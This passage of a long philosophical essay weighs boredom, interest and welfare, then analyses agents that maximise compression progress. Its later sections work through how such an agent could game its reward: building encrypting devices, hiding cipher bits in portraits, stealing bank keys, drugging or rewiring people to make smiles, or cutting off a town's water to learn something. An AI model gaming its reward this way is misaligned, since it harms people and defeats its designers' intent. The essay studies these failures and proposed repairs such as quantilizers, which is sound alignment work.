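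2. An ideal optimiser with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, values exploration only for the better methods it might find.
3. As the search continues, it brings diminishing returns.
4. The optimiser therefore explores less and less, and spends most of its time repeating the best method it has found.
5. By the human standard of similarity, this is the same thing over and over again.

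If this argument is right, an agent can make perfectly rational choices without ever developing human boredom, unless it already values novelty.

A small example shows how steps 2 to 4 work. An agent plays one game a day, and a game it already knows yields 10 points of whatever it values. An untried game yields 7 on average, but has a 5 per cent chance of being the best possible game, which yields 12. No other untried game beats 10, and a single day's play reveals what a game is worth. A trial therefore costs 3 points on the day, and has a 5 per cent chance of adding 2 points to each of the D days that remain:

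expected gain from a trial = 0.05 × 2 × D − 3

This is positive only if more than 30 days remain. An agent with 10,000 days left, or about 27 years, would start by trying a new game every day. It would find the best game after 20 trials on average, and would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it within 60 days. It would then play that game every day for the rest of the 27 years. If it never found the best game, it would stop searching with 30 days left and go back to the game worth 10.

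At first the agent behaves as if it were bored, because it keeps leaving a good game to try others. The commenter Tim Tyler based his reply on this kind of behaviour, arguing that boredom is useful to any optimiser in a large and mostly unexplored space because an efficient search doesn't keep sampling the same region. In his view, the paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because Yudkowsky has imagined a space it can exhaust, whereas a real project, such as spreading through a galaxy, would need extremely long experiments.

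Tyler is right that step 3 depends on the environment. If the best game stopped working after 100 days on average, and an equally good one was then hidden among the untried games, the agent would never stop searching, and the search would take about a sixth of its time. In other environments the search ends. Computers have solved every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that can consult the results has no reason to explore those endings. Nobody knows which of these cases engineering a galaxy would resemble.

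However, Tyler's reply doesn't show that the optimiser's boredom would resemble a human's. An agent that explores to keep up with a changing world would stop exploring as soon as the world stopped changing. Tyler's own example is a gold-mining machine that would never get bored with digging holes but would get bored with unprofitable scientific research, and many people would feel the opposite. So he gives a good reason to expect capable optimisers to explore, even for a very long time, but not to expect them to find the same things repetitive as humans do.

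Yudkowsky later claimed that the optimal balance of exploring and exploiting would lead to a worthless future, and Tyler objected that he had given almost no argument for this. The objection is fair as far as the five steps go, since they establish only that people would find such a future boring. Concluding that it would be worthless takes a further argument about how much is lost when one human value is missing.

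*Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about AI risk, also concludes that an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes would not experience boredom by default, and that if it did, it would not be bored by the same things as a human. The second claim is safer, because it holds even if Tyler is right that capable searchers behave as if they were bored.

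### People who are content with repetition

A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom*, apparently the economist Robin Hanson (others in the thread call him Robin), questions Step 1, asking whether Yudkowsky has described the human concept of boredom or just his own. The commenter argues that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. When they want something new, such as a car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

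One respondent asked whether these people eat the same food every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema, and suggested that their lives look repetitive only when described without much detail. The disagreement is again partly about what counts as similar. Ten years of a banker's life are all alike if each year is described as "earning a good salary", but not if they are described deal by deal.

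The same dispute arose over people who play Mario Kart thousands of times. A commenter suggested that they notice finer details and so find something new in every race, as he did each time he watched *King Kong*. Another replied that if novelty includes watching the same film repeatedly, people may need a different word for it. This is a serious problem for the criterion. If its defenders can decide what counts as similar after learning what somebody enjoys, they can find novelty in anything, including the grain of Peer's table legs, and the criterion no longer excludes the life it was meant to exclude.

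Yudkowsky partly answers Hanson by saying that his account describes how boredom should work in the long run, and that the brain's actual boredom probably depends on cruder signals such as predictability and effort. A survey of contented bankers would therefore not refute him. It would still be some evidence against him, because a claim about what people should want has to fit their considered judgements, and some people may still prefer bowling after thinking it over.

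### A hundred films and a hundred strangers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on ethics and decision theory, questioned why boredom deserves protection at all. *[SEQ RERUN] Scope Insensitivity* quotes the opening of his 2009 reply to Yudkowsky, "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity". Dai asks how much a reader would pay to see a typical film once and to see it 100 times, and then how much to save one stranger's life and to save 100. In both cases, most people would pay much less than 100 times as much. Yudkowsky treats the reaction to the film as a precious part of human nature, but the reaction to the strangers as an error to be corrected by multiplying. Years later, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai listed the essay among his early posts on places where Yudkowsky had not been careful enough.

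Dai notes that people value watching a film only for the good feelings it gives them, whereas some people value saving lives regardless of how it feels. He doesn't conclude that the two reactions are equally sound, but he holds that an argument for counting every life in full must not also prove that people should value the hundredth viewing of a film as much as the first. Appealing to the warm feeling of rescuing someone fails this test, because a good film produces a warm feeling too.

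Dai also doubts that people would keep all their boredom if they could edit it. A music lover who is no longer moved by a favourite piece, or a wife who wishes she were as much in love as she used to be, might choose to remove that particular boredom. But people who removed some boredoms and kept the rest could end up repeating the one thing that no longer bored them, which is close to Peer's situation between interventions by his exoself. Dai expects that on reflection people would weaken some boredoms and keep others. *Against Against Boredom* objects more strongly to eliminating boredom, arguing that this would serve people's feelings and not their well-being.

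A commenter pointed out that Dai's comparison isn't exact. The 100 viewings are of one film, so the proper parallel would be saving the same person 100 times, and the commenter admitted that he would lose patience with someone who needed saving so often. The 100 strangers are different people. The hundredth rescue may feel to the rescuer just like the others, and a measure of what the rescuer learns would score it close to zero, but it isn't a repetition in the sense that matters because the hundredth stranger has not been saved before.

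## Interest and welfare

How much boredom matters to a person's welfare depends on what welfare is. Philosophers have three standard accounts of welfare, and interest has a different role in each.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, so interest improves a life only if the person enjoys it. On desire accounts, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, so interest is good for those who want it. On list accounts, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. These usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and could include interest.

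Suppose a retired bus driver spends ten years learning to identify mosses. A hedonist can say this was good for him because he enjoyed it, a desire theorist because he wanted to do it, and an objective list theorist because he gained knowledge. None of them needs to treat interest as a good in itself. Anyone who thinks interest matters separately has to show that it improves a life even when pleasure, satisfied desire and knowledge stay the same.

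### Psychological richness

The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate make the main empirical case. In *A psychologically rich life* (2022), they argue that besides happy lives and meaningful lives there are psychologically rich ones, with a variety of interesting and perspective-changing experiences. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* summarises the contrast. A happy life has comfort, joy and security, and a meaningful life has significance, purpose and coherence. Curiosity and spontaneity help people to lead a rich life, which typically leads to wisdom.

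Psychological richness resembles the formal measures in that it involves changes in perspective. Someone whose perspective changes revises how they understand many other things, which is roughly what a large information gain or a burst of compression progress would involve. But psychologists measure richness by self-report. The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire asks people to rate statements about their experiences, such as that their life would make a good novel or film. According to *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, people give similar answers when they take it again, and the agreement between their ratings and those of people who know them is about as strong as it is for life satisfaction. The questionnaire therefore seems to measure something stable, which may or may not be part of welfare.

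Oishi and colleagues asked almost 4,000 people in nine countries which of the three lives they would ideally want. *An Infectious Silver Lining* reports that in each country 50 to 70 per cent chose a happy life, 25 to 38 per cent a meaningful one, and about 7 to 17 per cent a psychologically rich one. Oishi and Westgate also asked people about their biggest regret, and about a third said that undoing it would have made their lives psychologically richer.

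The survey probably understates how many people value richness, because it records only their first choice. Someone who weights happiness at 50 per cent, meaning at 30 per cent and richness at 20 per cent will choose the happy life, but may still give up a little comfort for more variety. The survey is weaker evidence that richness is part of welfare than that people value it. People may choose a rich life because they expect it to make them wise, or because they admire such lives. *An Infectious Silver Lining* treats a good life as broader than well-being, so a life can be desirable even when it isn't going well. Richness could then make a life worth choosing without making it go better for the person who lives it.

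The psychologist Todd Kashdan, who thinks his field accepted this third kind of good life too quickly, raises a similar doubt. In *Psychological Richness*, he asks readers to say quickly which of two lives went better, and suggests that anyone who hesitates has found the idea's weakness. Hesitation alone is weak evidence, since people also hesitate between a happy life and a meaningful one. But it is fair to object that someone can have varied experiences without it being clear whether they gained anything from them.

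*Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being* found that people with psychologically rich lives reported more physical symptoms, more worries about family and a tendency toward social isolation, as well as more resilience and personal growth. Life satisfaction and meaning were associated with better physical health and stronger social ties. These are correlations, and illness or a family crisis could easily make a life both harder and more eventful.

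Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, looked for the emotions that best distinguish happy, meaningful and rich lives, in samples of 158 and 435 people. Satisfaction and a lack of regret distinguished the happy life in both samples. The rich life was associated with grief in both, along with passion and delight in the first and thrill and compassion in the second. A hedonist would count the grief against the rich life. Oishi and Westgate could answer that this is why a measure of happiness misses what is good about such lives, but that answer assumes that these lives contain some good other than happiness.

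### Besser's defence of the interesting

Lorraine Besser, a philosopher who worked with Oishi on the early theory of psychological richness, defines the interesting in *Engagement, Experience, and Value* (2023) as "the qualitative feature of our experience of robust cognitive engagement", which is how it feels when something holds a person's mind and the person responds to it. In *The Interesting and the Pleasant*, Besser (2023) argues that this quality is a value distinct from pleasure, and that hedonists are wrong to assume that experiences can be good or bad only by being pleasant or painful. In her account of how the argument developed, published in Hachette Book Group's *Ready to Live Your Best Life*, she presents the interesting as what makes psychological richness good in itself.

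The clearest examples of Besser's position are experiences that are absorbing but unpleasant. A man who spends a weekend reading his dead father's letters may feel miserable for most of it and still be glad of the experience, and not only because of what he learned. A hedonist can reply that "pleasure" covers any experience that people welcome for how it feels. The weekend would then count as pleasant, but this reply concedes most of what Besser wants, because pleasure would include things as different as a warm bath and an absorbing sorrow. A desire theorist can reply more easily that the man wanted to read the letters and got what he wanted.

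Besser's account gives limited support to formal criteria. She defines the interesting by the person's response, so the same book can be more interesting for one person than for another with the same knowledge. In Geana's gambling experiment, people who had the same things to learn similarly differed in how bored they were. A formula for learning might predict the felt quality Besser describes, but it would be a proxy for that quality.

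### Interesting to whom

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people could still value if technology had solved every practical problem. He distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which technology could eliminate, from the possibility that life would be boring in some more objective sense. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, he considers increasing the amount of interestingness in the universe as one of several possible sources of meaning, but then complicates the idea rather than proposing it as the answer.

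One complication is that interestingness may run out. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Bostrom allows that a few decades of study might permanently use up the interest one person can get from Shakespeare. A review with the same title as the book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), reports that he also asks whether astronomically large populations would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting.

These two worries depend on different ideas of what interestingness is a property of. A long life eventually runs out of interest because the person has learned most of what there is to learn. A large population runs out of it only if a life becomes less interesting by resembling other lives, including those of people the person living it has never heard of.

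Suppose two astronomers, on planets that never communicate, make the same discovery on the same night after years of work, and are equally excited. An observer who keeps a record of both planets can store the second discovery in a few bits, as a copy of the first. If interestingness is a property of this record, the second astronomer's night adds almost nothing, but if it is a property of her life, her night is just as interesting as it would be if the first astronomer didn't exist.

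For questions of welfare, the second answer seems right. It is hard to believe that events on a planet she will never hear about affect how well her night went for her. Scientists do care about being first, and an account of welfare that counts achievements or satisfied desires can allow for that. Her loss would then be that she was not first, and it would be the same if the discovery were dull.

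The statement about novels and films in the richness questionnaire has the same ambiguity. The events that make a film good interest the audience, but the characters might much rather avoid them.

### Catastrophe and contentment

*God Mode is Boring*, an essay that compares imaginary worlds, relies on the difference between what interests an audience and what is good for the characters. In "Galactic Westeros", named after the setting of *Game of Thrones*, trillions of people live among great houses, intrigues, wars and beautiful art, but many are slaves or otherwise miserable, and average happiness is barely above zero. "Muzak & Potatoes", which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, also has trillions of lives barely worth living, but lacks the drama. The essay does not claim that interest requires misery, since its small, comfortable society of Pala has relationships, growth and culture.

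Many readers would probably rather Galactic Westeros existed than Muzak & Potatoes. But they can see all of its courts and wars at once, while a slave in one of its mines sees little besides the mine. The preference may be reasonable as a view about which world is more worth having and still be weak evidence about which world's inhabitants have better lives.

Suppose a pharmacist lives through a two-year siege of her city. She learns to purify water, to tell types of shell apart by their sound, and to judge which neighbours she can trust. She is seldom bored, and her life would make a good film. If welfare were the same as learning, these might be the best two years of her life, which is absurd.

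The pharmacist's siege is compatible with the weaker claim that interest is one good among several, because hunger and fear can outweigh interest. One way to test that claim is to compare her with a neighbour who suffers just as much but spends the two years in a cellar with nothing to do. The siege was plausibly slightly less bad for the pharmacist. But part of the difference could come from her being useful to other people, which would improve her life even if the work were monotonous.

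The opposite case is a man who runs a village post office for forty years. He knows his customers, grows leeks, and learns very little after the first few years. Unlike Peer with his table legs, he has not altered his mind to make himself content. If he has thought about other lives and still prefers his own, we would need a very strong argument to accept a criterion that ranks his life near the bottom, and none of the survey evidence provides one. Oishi and Westgate treat happiness, meaning and richness as separate desirable features of a life, so in their view he can live well without one of them.

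A defender of the weaker claim would say that the postmaster's life would have been better with more variety, other things being equal. That may be true, but it is of little practical use to him, because more variety would have meant less of the security and close company he valued.

### A machine that supplies interest

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the standard objection to the view that only experiences matter for welfare. A person in the machine floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, and has whatever experiences they chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, they believe it is all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought people want to do things rather than just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality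 that nobody has manufactured.

The experience machine could supply interest instead of pleasure. It might simulate a planet with its own chemistry, languages and history, and reveal each regularity when the occupant was ready to learn it. This planet could easily give its occupant more compression progress per hour than the real world, where evidence is patchy and experiments fail. Anyone who identifies welfare with compression progress should therefore plug in. Besser's account has a similar problem because it treats interest as a quality of experience, and the experiences could be the same inside the machine as outside.

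A list theorist can say that the occupant's beliefs about the planet are false and so aren't knowledge. If the machine taught real mathematics instead, the occupant would know true theorems, and refusing to enter would be harder to justify on Nozick's grounds, though most people would probably still miss their friends. A formula that scores only the data and the observer's compressor accounts for neither truth nor friendship.

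Some philosophers reply that people refuse the machine mainly because they are attached to the life they already have. A person who learned that they had been in the machine all along might well decide to stay. This weakens the refusal as evidence that something besides experience matters, although the person might stay because they care about the people they know, even simulated ones, and not because they think only experiences matter. Those who count interest as one good among several can avoid the dispute by accepting that life in the machine would be very interesting but lack other goods.

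### Switching between videos

An ordinary video site already offers endless new stimuli, and a bored viewer can move on at once. Tam and Inzlicht's *Fast-Forward to Boredom* reports seven experiments on whether moving on reduces boredom. In one, 231 students imagined watching videos for ten minutes with and without the option to skip. They predicted they would be less bored with the option, and 81 per cent preferred to have it.

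Other participants actually watched or read something under both conditions. Those who could not switch had a single video or article. Those who could switch had several to choose from, one long video they could skip through, or the whole of YouTube. The table gives average boredom on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Without switching | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about videos | 231 students | 4.59 | 3.56 |
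| Switching between videos | 159 students | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Skipping within a video | 166 students | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| YouTube, own choice of videos | 174 students | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Switching between articles | 178 US adults | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Switching between videos | 175 US adults | 2.38 | 2.40 |

In the first two experiments with real videos, students who could switch were more bored and found the videos less satisfying and less meaningful. On YouTube the effect was small, and satisfaction hardly differed. That comparison also favored the single video, because students had unlimited time to choose it before their ten minutes began, while those who could switch had to search during theirs.

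The effect disappeared among the adults, who were older on average and came from more varied backgrounds. In the experiment with articles, people were more bored in whichever condition came second. When Tam and Inzlicht compared only the first conditions, switching again looked more boring, but they had not planned this analysis and the result only just reached significance. In the last experiment, people who could switch were more aware of what else they could be doing, a proposed explanation for the effect, but were no more bored. The safest conclusion is that switching to avoid boredom can make young people more bored when they watch videos.

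The results are stronger evidence against novelty as a component of welfare than against compression progress. A viewer who leaves every video after a minute sees many new things but rarely stays long enough to learn from any of them. However, Tam and Inzlicht did not measure learning, and they explain the boredom in terms of attention. In their view, people switch because they are less absorbed than they want to be, and the switching keeps them from becoming absorbed.

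### Engagement and endorsement

Another of the experiments shows that a measure of behaviour can mislead badly. Tam and Inzlicht gave 140 adults ten minutes each with a set of boring videos and a set of interesting ones. People skipped to the next video an average of about 9.6 times in the boring set and 6.3 times in the interesting one. A company that counted videos opened would conclude that the boring set was more engaging. But viewers rated their satisfaction at 2.8 out of 7 for the boring set and 5.1 for the interesting one.

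Some evidence from outside the laboratory points to the same gap. Tam and Inzlicht cite a 2021 study by Dora and colleagues that recorded people's boredom and phone use every hour at work. People were more likely to use their phones when they were bored, but were more bored after using them. In a 2024 study by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, people's boredom also rose when they used X, formerly Twitter. Neither finding proves that the phone or the site caused the increase, because people may reach for a phone when they are already becoming more bored.

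Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets the platform's algorithm chose for them. They also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility in the timeline, but it may also have shown people fewer tweets from the other political side. Ranking by what people say they want therefore differs from ranking by engagement, but it has its own faults.

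The students who predicted that switching would relieve their boredom illustrate one of those faults. They had thought about the question, at least briefly, and most of them were wrong. A preference is better evidence about welfare when the person has experienced both options and compared them. Even then, a rating taken after ten minutes is weak evidence of whether the person would endorse ten years of the same habit.

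### The symmetry theory of valence

Michael Edward Johnson has proposed a formal criterion that applies directly to experience. His short book *Principia Qualia* (2016) inspired the founding of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a non-profit that studies consciousness. His theory concerns valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. As QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* states it, the symmetry of the mathematical object that describes a moment of consciousness precisely determines that moment's valence. In symbols,

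valence(e) = f(S(M(e)))

where e is an experience, M(e) is the mathematical object that describes it, S measures that object's symmetry, and f is a function that rises with S.

Symmetry makes things compressible. For example, a mirror-symmetric picture can be reconstructed from one half and the instruction to reflect it. The reverse does not hold, since the digits of π are highly compressible but have no obvious symmetry. Johnson's theory is therefore similar to, but narrower than, the claim that pleasant experiences are the ones with short descriptions.

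If the theory were true, hedonists would have the short formula they lack. It would also explain why, as QRI points out, a catchy song and a difficult problem may each be enjoyable alone but not together, and why lying on a beach is less pleasant for someone who feels restless. A theory about the structure of the whole experience can account for this more easily than one that assigns a fixed amount of pleasure to each activity. The theory also makes the bold prediction that the dull toothache must contain some asymmetry that the hour of dozing in the sun lacks.

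Nobody can check this yet, because nobody knows how to construct M(e) for any experience. Johnson has not settled on a definition of S either. He says a complete theory of consciousness would make the right measure of symmetry obvious. Until then, the formula can't be used to rank any two experiences.

QRI's researchers have proposed a substitute that they can measure. They would use brain scans to break brain activity down into the natural patterns of vibration that the brain's wiring supports, much as a chord can be broken down into notes. They would then score how consonant or dissonant the patterns are with one another, expecting more consonance in pleasant states. A critic suggested scanning people while they are suffering and while they are at peace to see whether the scores differ. Johnson had no such results, and no test appears to have been published since. A negative result would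 be hard to interpret, because the fault could lie in the scans, the method of finding the patterns, or the assumption that consonance in the brain reflects symmetry in the experience.

Research on music offers some indirect evidence. In *Sensory cortical response to uncertainty and low salience*, listeners in Cambridge and Buenos Aires rated consonant intervals as more positive than strongly dissonant ones, with intermediate intervals in between. *Crossmodal Harmony* reviews wider evidence that musical traditions around the world favour similar intervals, but mentions a couple of groups without a Western-style tonal system who apparently have no preference for consonance. These findings are about sounds, so applying them to Johnson's theory requires assuming that symmetry in a sound carries over into the experience of hearing it. Listeners who dislike a perfect fifth or enjoy a dissonance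 would be equally problematic.

*A review of Principia Qualia* objects that Johnson moves too quickly from the symmetry of an experience to the symmetry of a physical system. Without a theory relating the two, uniform rocks might count as happy. Johnson can answer that rocks have no experiences for the formula to score, but he then needs a separate account of which things have experiences. The review also treats interestingness as valuable, and argues that it is closer to complexity than to simplicity. A commenter on the review adds that novelty, diversity and curiosity also contribute to the quality of experience, so no single scale could capture it.

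This last objection does not affect the theory of valence, since an experience could be perfectly pleasant without being interesting. But if Besser is right that interest is a separate good, the objection is a reason not to use symmetry as a measure of welfare. A state of unchanging bliss, for example, might have the highest possible symmetry but offer nothing to learn.

Johnson noticed a related difficulty when applying his hypothesis to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory assigns each physical system a quantity called Φ that is supposed to measure how conscious it is. Johnson found that Φ falls very rapidly when one tries to maximise symmetry, so the search for the most pleasant experience could end in a system that hardly experiences anything. In his reply to the review, he said that the book isn't an argument for filling the universe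 with pleasure and that he now favours virtue ethics. He also pointed to a shorter paper from 2023, written after he left QRI, which he considers clearer and better on empirical tests, though narrower in scope.

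## What an agent does when it maximises compression progress

Nobody can build a machine that maximises Johnson's measure of valence, because nobody can calculate it. But programmers can approximate compression progress with an ordinary compressor, and since 1991 Schmidhuber has built agents that pursue such approximations. A capable agent of this kind would look for whatever saves it the most bits, so whether compression progress is a safe target depends on what saves the most bits.

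### The exchange in New York

The best-known answer is Yudkowsky's. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Alignment*, he recalls hearing Schmidhuber at an early Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. By his account, Schmidhuber offered a "one true utility function" for AI systems, which was to maximise the increase in the compression of environmental data. Science compresses what people observe and, on this view, so does art. Yudkowsky says that during questions he described a device that would score far higher by encrypting a stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key and then revealing the key.

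It is uncertain how much Schmidhuber claimed in the talk, which his web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* dates to 3 October 2009. The New Atlantis (2009) covered it live and describes the theory at some length, including the boring dark room and an artist who could supposedly draw Barack Obama's face in five lines, but mentions neither a utility function for AI nor Yudkowsky's question. A blogger typing during a talk could easily have missed both. Still, the claim that Schmidhuber offered compression as a complete goal for AI rests on Yudkowsky, who told the story mockingly almost seven years later.

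Schmidhuber makes a more limited proposal in his 2008 paper. He says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he adds the reward for curiosity to the reward for solving them. But an appendix also defines "optimal pure curiosity behavior" for an agent with no outside rewards, which always chooses the action with the largest expected sum of future curiosity rewards. Yudkowsky's objection applies to that agent regardless of what Schmidhuber said in New York.

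### A billion bits and one key

The objection can be set out as an argument with five premises.

1. The agent's reward is the number of bits that an improved compressor saves on the agent's whole history.
2. The agent may create the data it learns from.
3. A cheap device can produce data that the agent can't compress until it sees a short key, and can compress almost completely afterwards.
4. Hardly anything else saves as many bits for each bit the agent observes.
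5. A capable agent will discover this and act on it.

The agent will therefore build such devices and run them for as long as it can, and it will have no reason to do science or make art.

Schmidhuber supplies the reward rule and wants agents to earn the reward by "finding or creating" regularities. The device assumes that strong ciphers exist, a conjecture most cryptographers accept.

Suppose the device picks a 256-bit key at random, hides it, and uses it to encrypt a billion 1s. The output looks random, so the agent has to record it bit by bit. Then the device displays the key to the agent, which already knows how the cipher works.

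| Stage | Bits needed to record the stream | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The device has not started | 0 | 0 |
| The stream has arrived, but the key is hidden | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| The device has shown the key | 286 | 999,999,714 |

The last 286 bits consist of the key and about 30 bits for the length of the stream. The agent earns almost a billion bits of reward by reading a key that would fit on one line of a page, and the device can then pick another. The key must be hidden at first, because a key the agent chose would already be in its history and there would be nothing to learn.

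It is hard to see what could do better than the device. An agent can't save more bits than it observes, provided its compressor can fall back on storing data unchanged, and the device comes within 286 bits of that limit for every billion bits observed. A film or an experiment falls well short of the limit, because the agent can predict some of the data beforehand and still can't predict all of it afterwards.

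Schmidhuber puts human sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second, which comes to 300 trillion bits over a lifetime of 3 billion seconds. Even the best education in art and science could not save a person more bits than that through compression. A device that produced a billion bits a second would produce that many in three and a half days.

Yudkowsky uses the story to illustrate what he calls unforeseen instantiation. People who try to guess what would maximise a formula think of outcomes they already like, such as science, and never consider the strange ones. A machine searches a larger, or at least different, set of options. A weak agent might never find the device either, so the objection applies mainly to capable agents.

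### Rayhawk's thought experiment

Steve Rayhawk made much the same objection in 2009, in a private communication. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, reports it and works out when it succeeds. A pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2^n bits. The agent doesn't know the seed at first but can look it up. If c is the length of the generator's program, then

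progress = 2^n − (n + c)

With a 2,000-bit program, a 20-bit seed gives about a million bits of progress, and a 30-bit seed gives about a billion. Each extra bit in the seed roughly doubles the reward, so the agent can increase its reward without limit. According to Looks, most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting.

Whether the trick works depends on how the agent counts computing time. Suppose it ignores computing time. Before seeing the seed, the agent can write a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the start of the sequence, and then generates the rest. To identify the right seed, the program has to contain only slightly more than n bits of the sequence. The agent therefore already has a description of about n bits, and replacing those bits with the n-bit seed makes it practically no shorter.

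Now suppose the agent adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, as in one of Schmidhuber's versions. Testing 2^n seeds takes about n steps each, so the charge for the search is

log₂(n × 2^n) = n + log₂ n

Once the agent has the seed, it only has to generate the 2^n bits. This takes about 2^n steps, which count as n bits. The seed therefore saves log₂ n bits, or about 5 bits when n is 30.

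That figure is small because Rayhawk chose a sequence 2^n bits long. With a 256-bit key and a billion-bit stream, the search counts for 264 bits and generating the stream for only 30, so the key saves 234 bits. The table compares the ways of counting, leaving out the fixed lengths of the programs.

| How the agent counts cost | Before the key | After the key | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, with unlimited computing | 286 | 286 | 0 |
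| Length plus log of running time, with unlimited computing | 550 | 316 | 234 |
| Length only, with programs it can really run | 1,000,000,000 | 286 | 999,999,714 |
| Length plus log of running time, with programs it can really run | 1,000,000,030 | 316 | 999,999,714 |

No real agent could finish the search, because a computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^41 times the present age of the universe. As Looks points out, the principle of compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, and those are the agents the trick works on. Schmidhuber can't avoid this problem by assuming more computing power, because an observer with unlimited computing power could also find the program for π by brute force and would have little left to be curious about.

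Rayhawk's version has a weakness that Yudkowsky's lacks. An agent that can read a sequence of 2^n bits has almost enough computing power for the n × 2^n steps of the search. For a 30-bit seed, the search takes about 32 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes, so a sensible agent would find the seed without looking it up. In Yudkowsky's version, the key can be long even when the stream is short enough to read.

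### Weighting the data

Looks suggests making compression progress count for more on some data than on others:

reward = Σ wᵢ × (bits saved on data of kind i)

The weight wᵢ would be zero for pseudorandom sequences and positive for things like images of human faces and the knowledge in books. He calls this somewhat less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical. He also thinks it describes people better, most obviously their interest in faces and relationships. He holds that music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in bodily experience. This claim is much more contentious, and he cites two books for it but gives little argument.

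The weights make the criterion informal because they depend on what the data depict, such as a face, so two sets of data with identical description lengths can receive different scores. Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer complaints about content by saying that knowing the content amounts to having a better prior, but that doesn't help here. A prior predicts where the savings will come from, while Looks's weights determine which savings matter. An agent with a perfect prior would know that the encrypting device yields the largest savings.

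An agent could also get around the weights. Suppose it makes a thousand portraits of a million pixels each and lets the cipher set the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness. The pictures look normal, and a program that sorts data by kind would class them as faces, but they contain the same billion bits as before. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. His example is an AI system that produces smiles by giving people heroin. After its programmers penalise drugs, it alters people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

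Looks could instead apply the weights to the regularities rather than the files containing them, so that learning the shape of a nose would count but learning the key would not. This is an improvement, but somebody would then have to weight every regularity that a very capable learner might discover, including those no human has thought of.

### Restricting what the agent can create

Another repair is to reward progress only on data the agent did not create. This rules out the encrypting device, but also much of what the theory was meant to explain. Schmidhuber's artists earn their reward by making new patterns, and his physicists design experiments to produce new data. A particle collider and an encrypting device are both machines an agent builds to observe the output. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also want self-improving systems to generate their own problems.

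The restriction wouldn't even be enough, since people encrypt enormous amounts of data every day. An agent could record the traffic between a bank and its customers, none of which it created, and then look for the keys. It would have a strong incentive to steal them.

A neater repair is to change the formula so that the agent loses reward for every bit that new data adds to its record. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history, so the agent loses nothing by taking in a billion unreadable bits and is later rewarded for the whole saving. Under the changed formula, it would lose a billion when the stream arrived and gain 999,999,714 when it saw the key, for a net loss of 286, so the device would no longer be worth building. But over a lifetime these gains and losses add up to minus the length of the final record. An agent that started with an empty record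 would therefore do best by observing nothing, which puts it back in the dark room. Schmidhuber's formula gets the agent out of the room because it doesn't penalise new data, but this also makes the device worth building.

### Stopping short of the maximum

Designers might keep the formula but have the agent pursue it less hard. In his notes to the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky (2016) points to work on mild optimisation, including Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers". A quantilizer takes a range of actions that are ordinary in some sense, such as what a human researcher might do on a given day, ranks them by the formula, and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

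If the agent picks from the top 1 per cent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original range. Suppose one researcher in a million would spend the day building an encrypting device for its own sake. The agent would then build one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 on any given day, so it might still build one over 10,000 days. It would usually do something that a productive researcher might do, which is a much better result than pure maximisation. However, most of the protection comes from the human researchers, who avoid the device for reasons not in the formula.

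A cap on the reward is cruder. Schmidhuber's agents can add curiosity rewards to outside rewards, and if the device gives a billion bits a second, a teacher's rewards are unlikely to compete. If curiosity rewards were limited to 10,000 bits a day, the agent could reach that limit with the device in about ten microseconds and spend the rest of the day on the teacher's problems. This might be quite safe, but the agent would no longer explore out of curiosity, which was the purpose of the reward.

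### Knowledge-seeking agents

The formula could also reward what the agent has learned instead of what it has saved. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter have studied idealised "knowledge-seeking agents", whose only reward is the information they gain about their environment. The agents' hypotheses can include every environment a computer could simulate.

For such an agent, the key is worth at most 256 bits, because it picks out one possibility among 2^256. Making the stream a thousand times as long would add nothing. If the device draws each new key by a truly random process that the agent already understands, the key is worth nothing, because it reveals nothing more about how the environment works. A knowledge-seeking agent therefore has no special reason to build encrypting devices, and it would ignore a noisy television for the same reason.

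Two difficulties remain. First, keys that somebody has already written down are facts about the environment, so the idealised agent would find a long list of them as attractive as a telephone directory. Second, the agent needs unlimited computing power. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that researchers have also measured information gain over a model's predictions of existing data. On such a measure, the key could change the predictions for a billion digits at once, so the trick would work again.

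Knowledge-seeking agents also have no preference about subject matter. Such an agent could cut off a town's water supply to learn what happens, because that information counts the same as any other.

### Whether compression is still worth something

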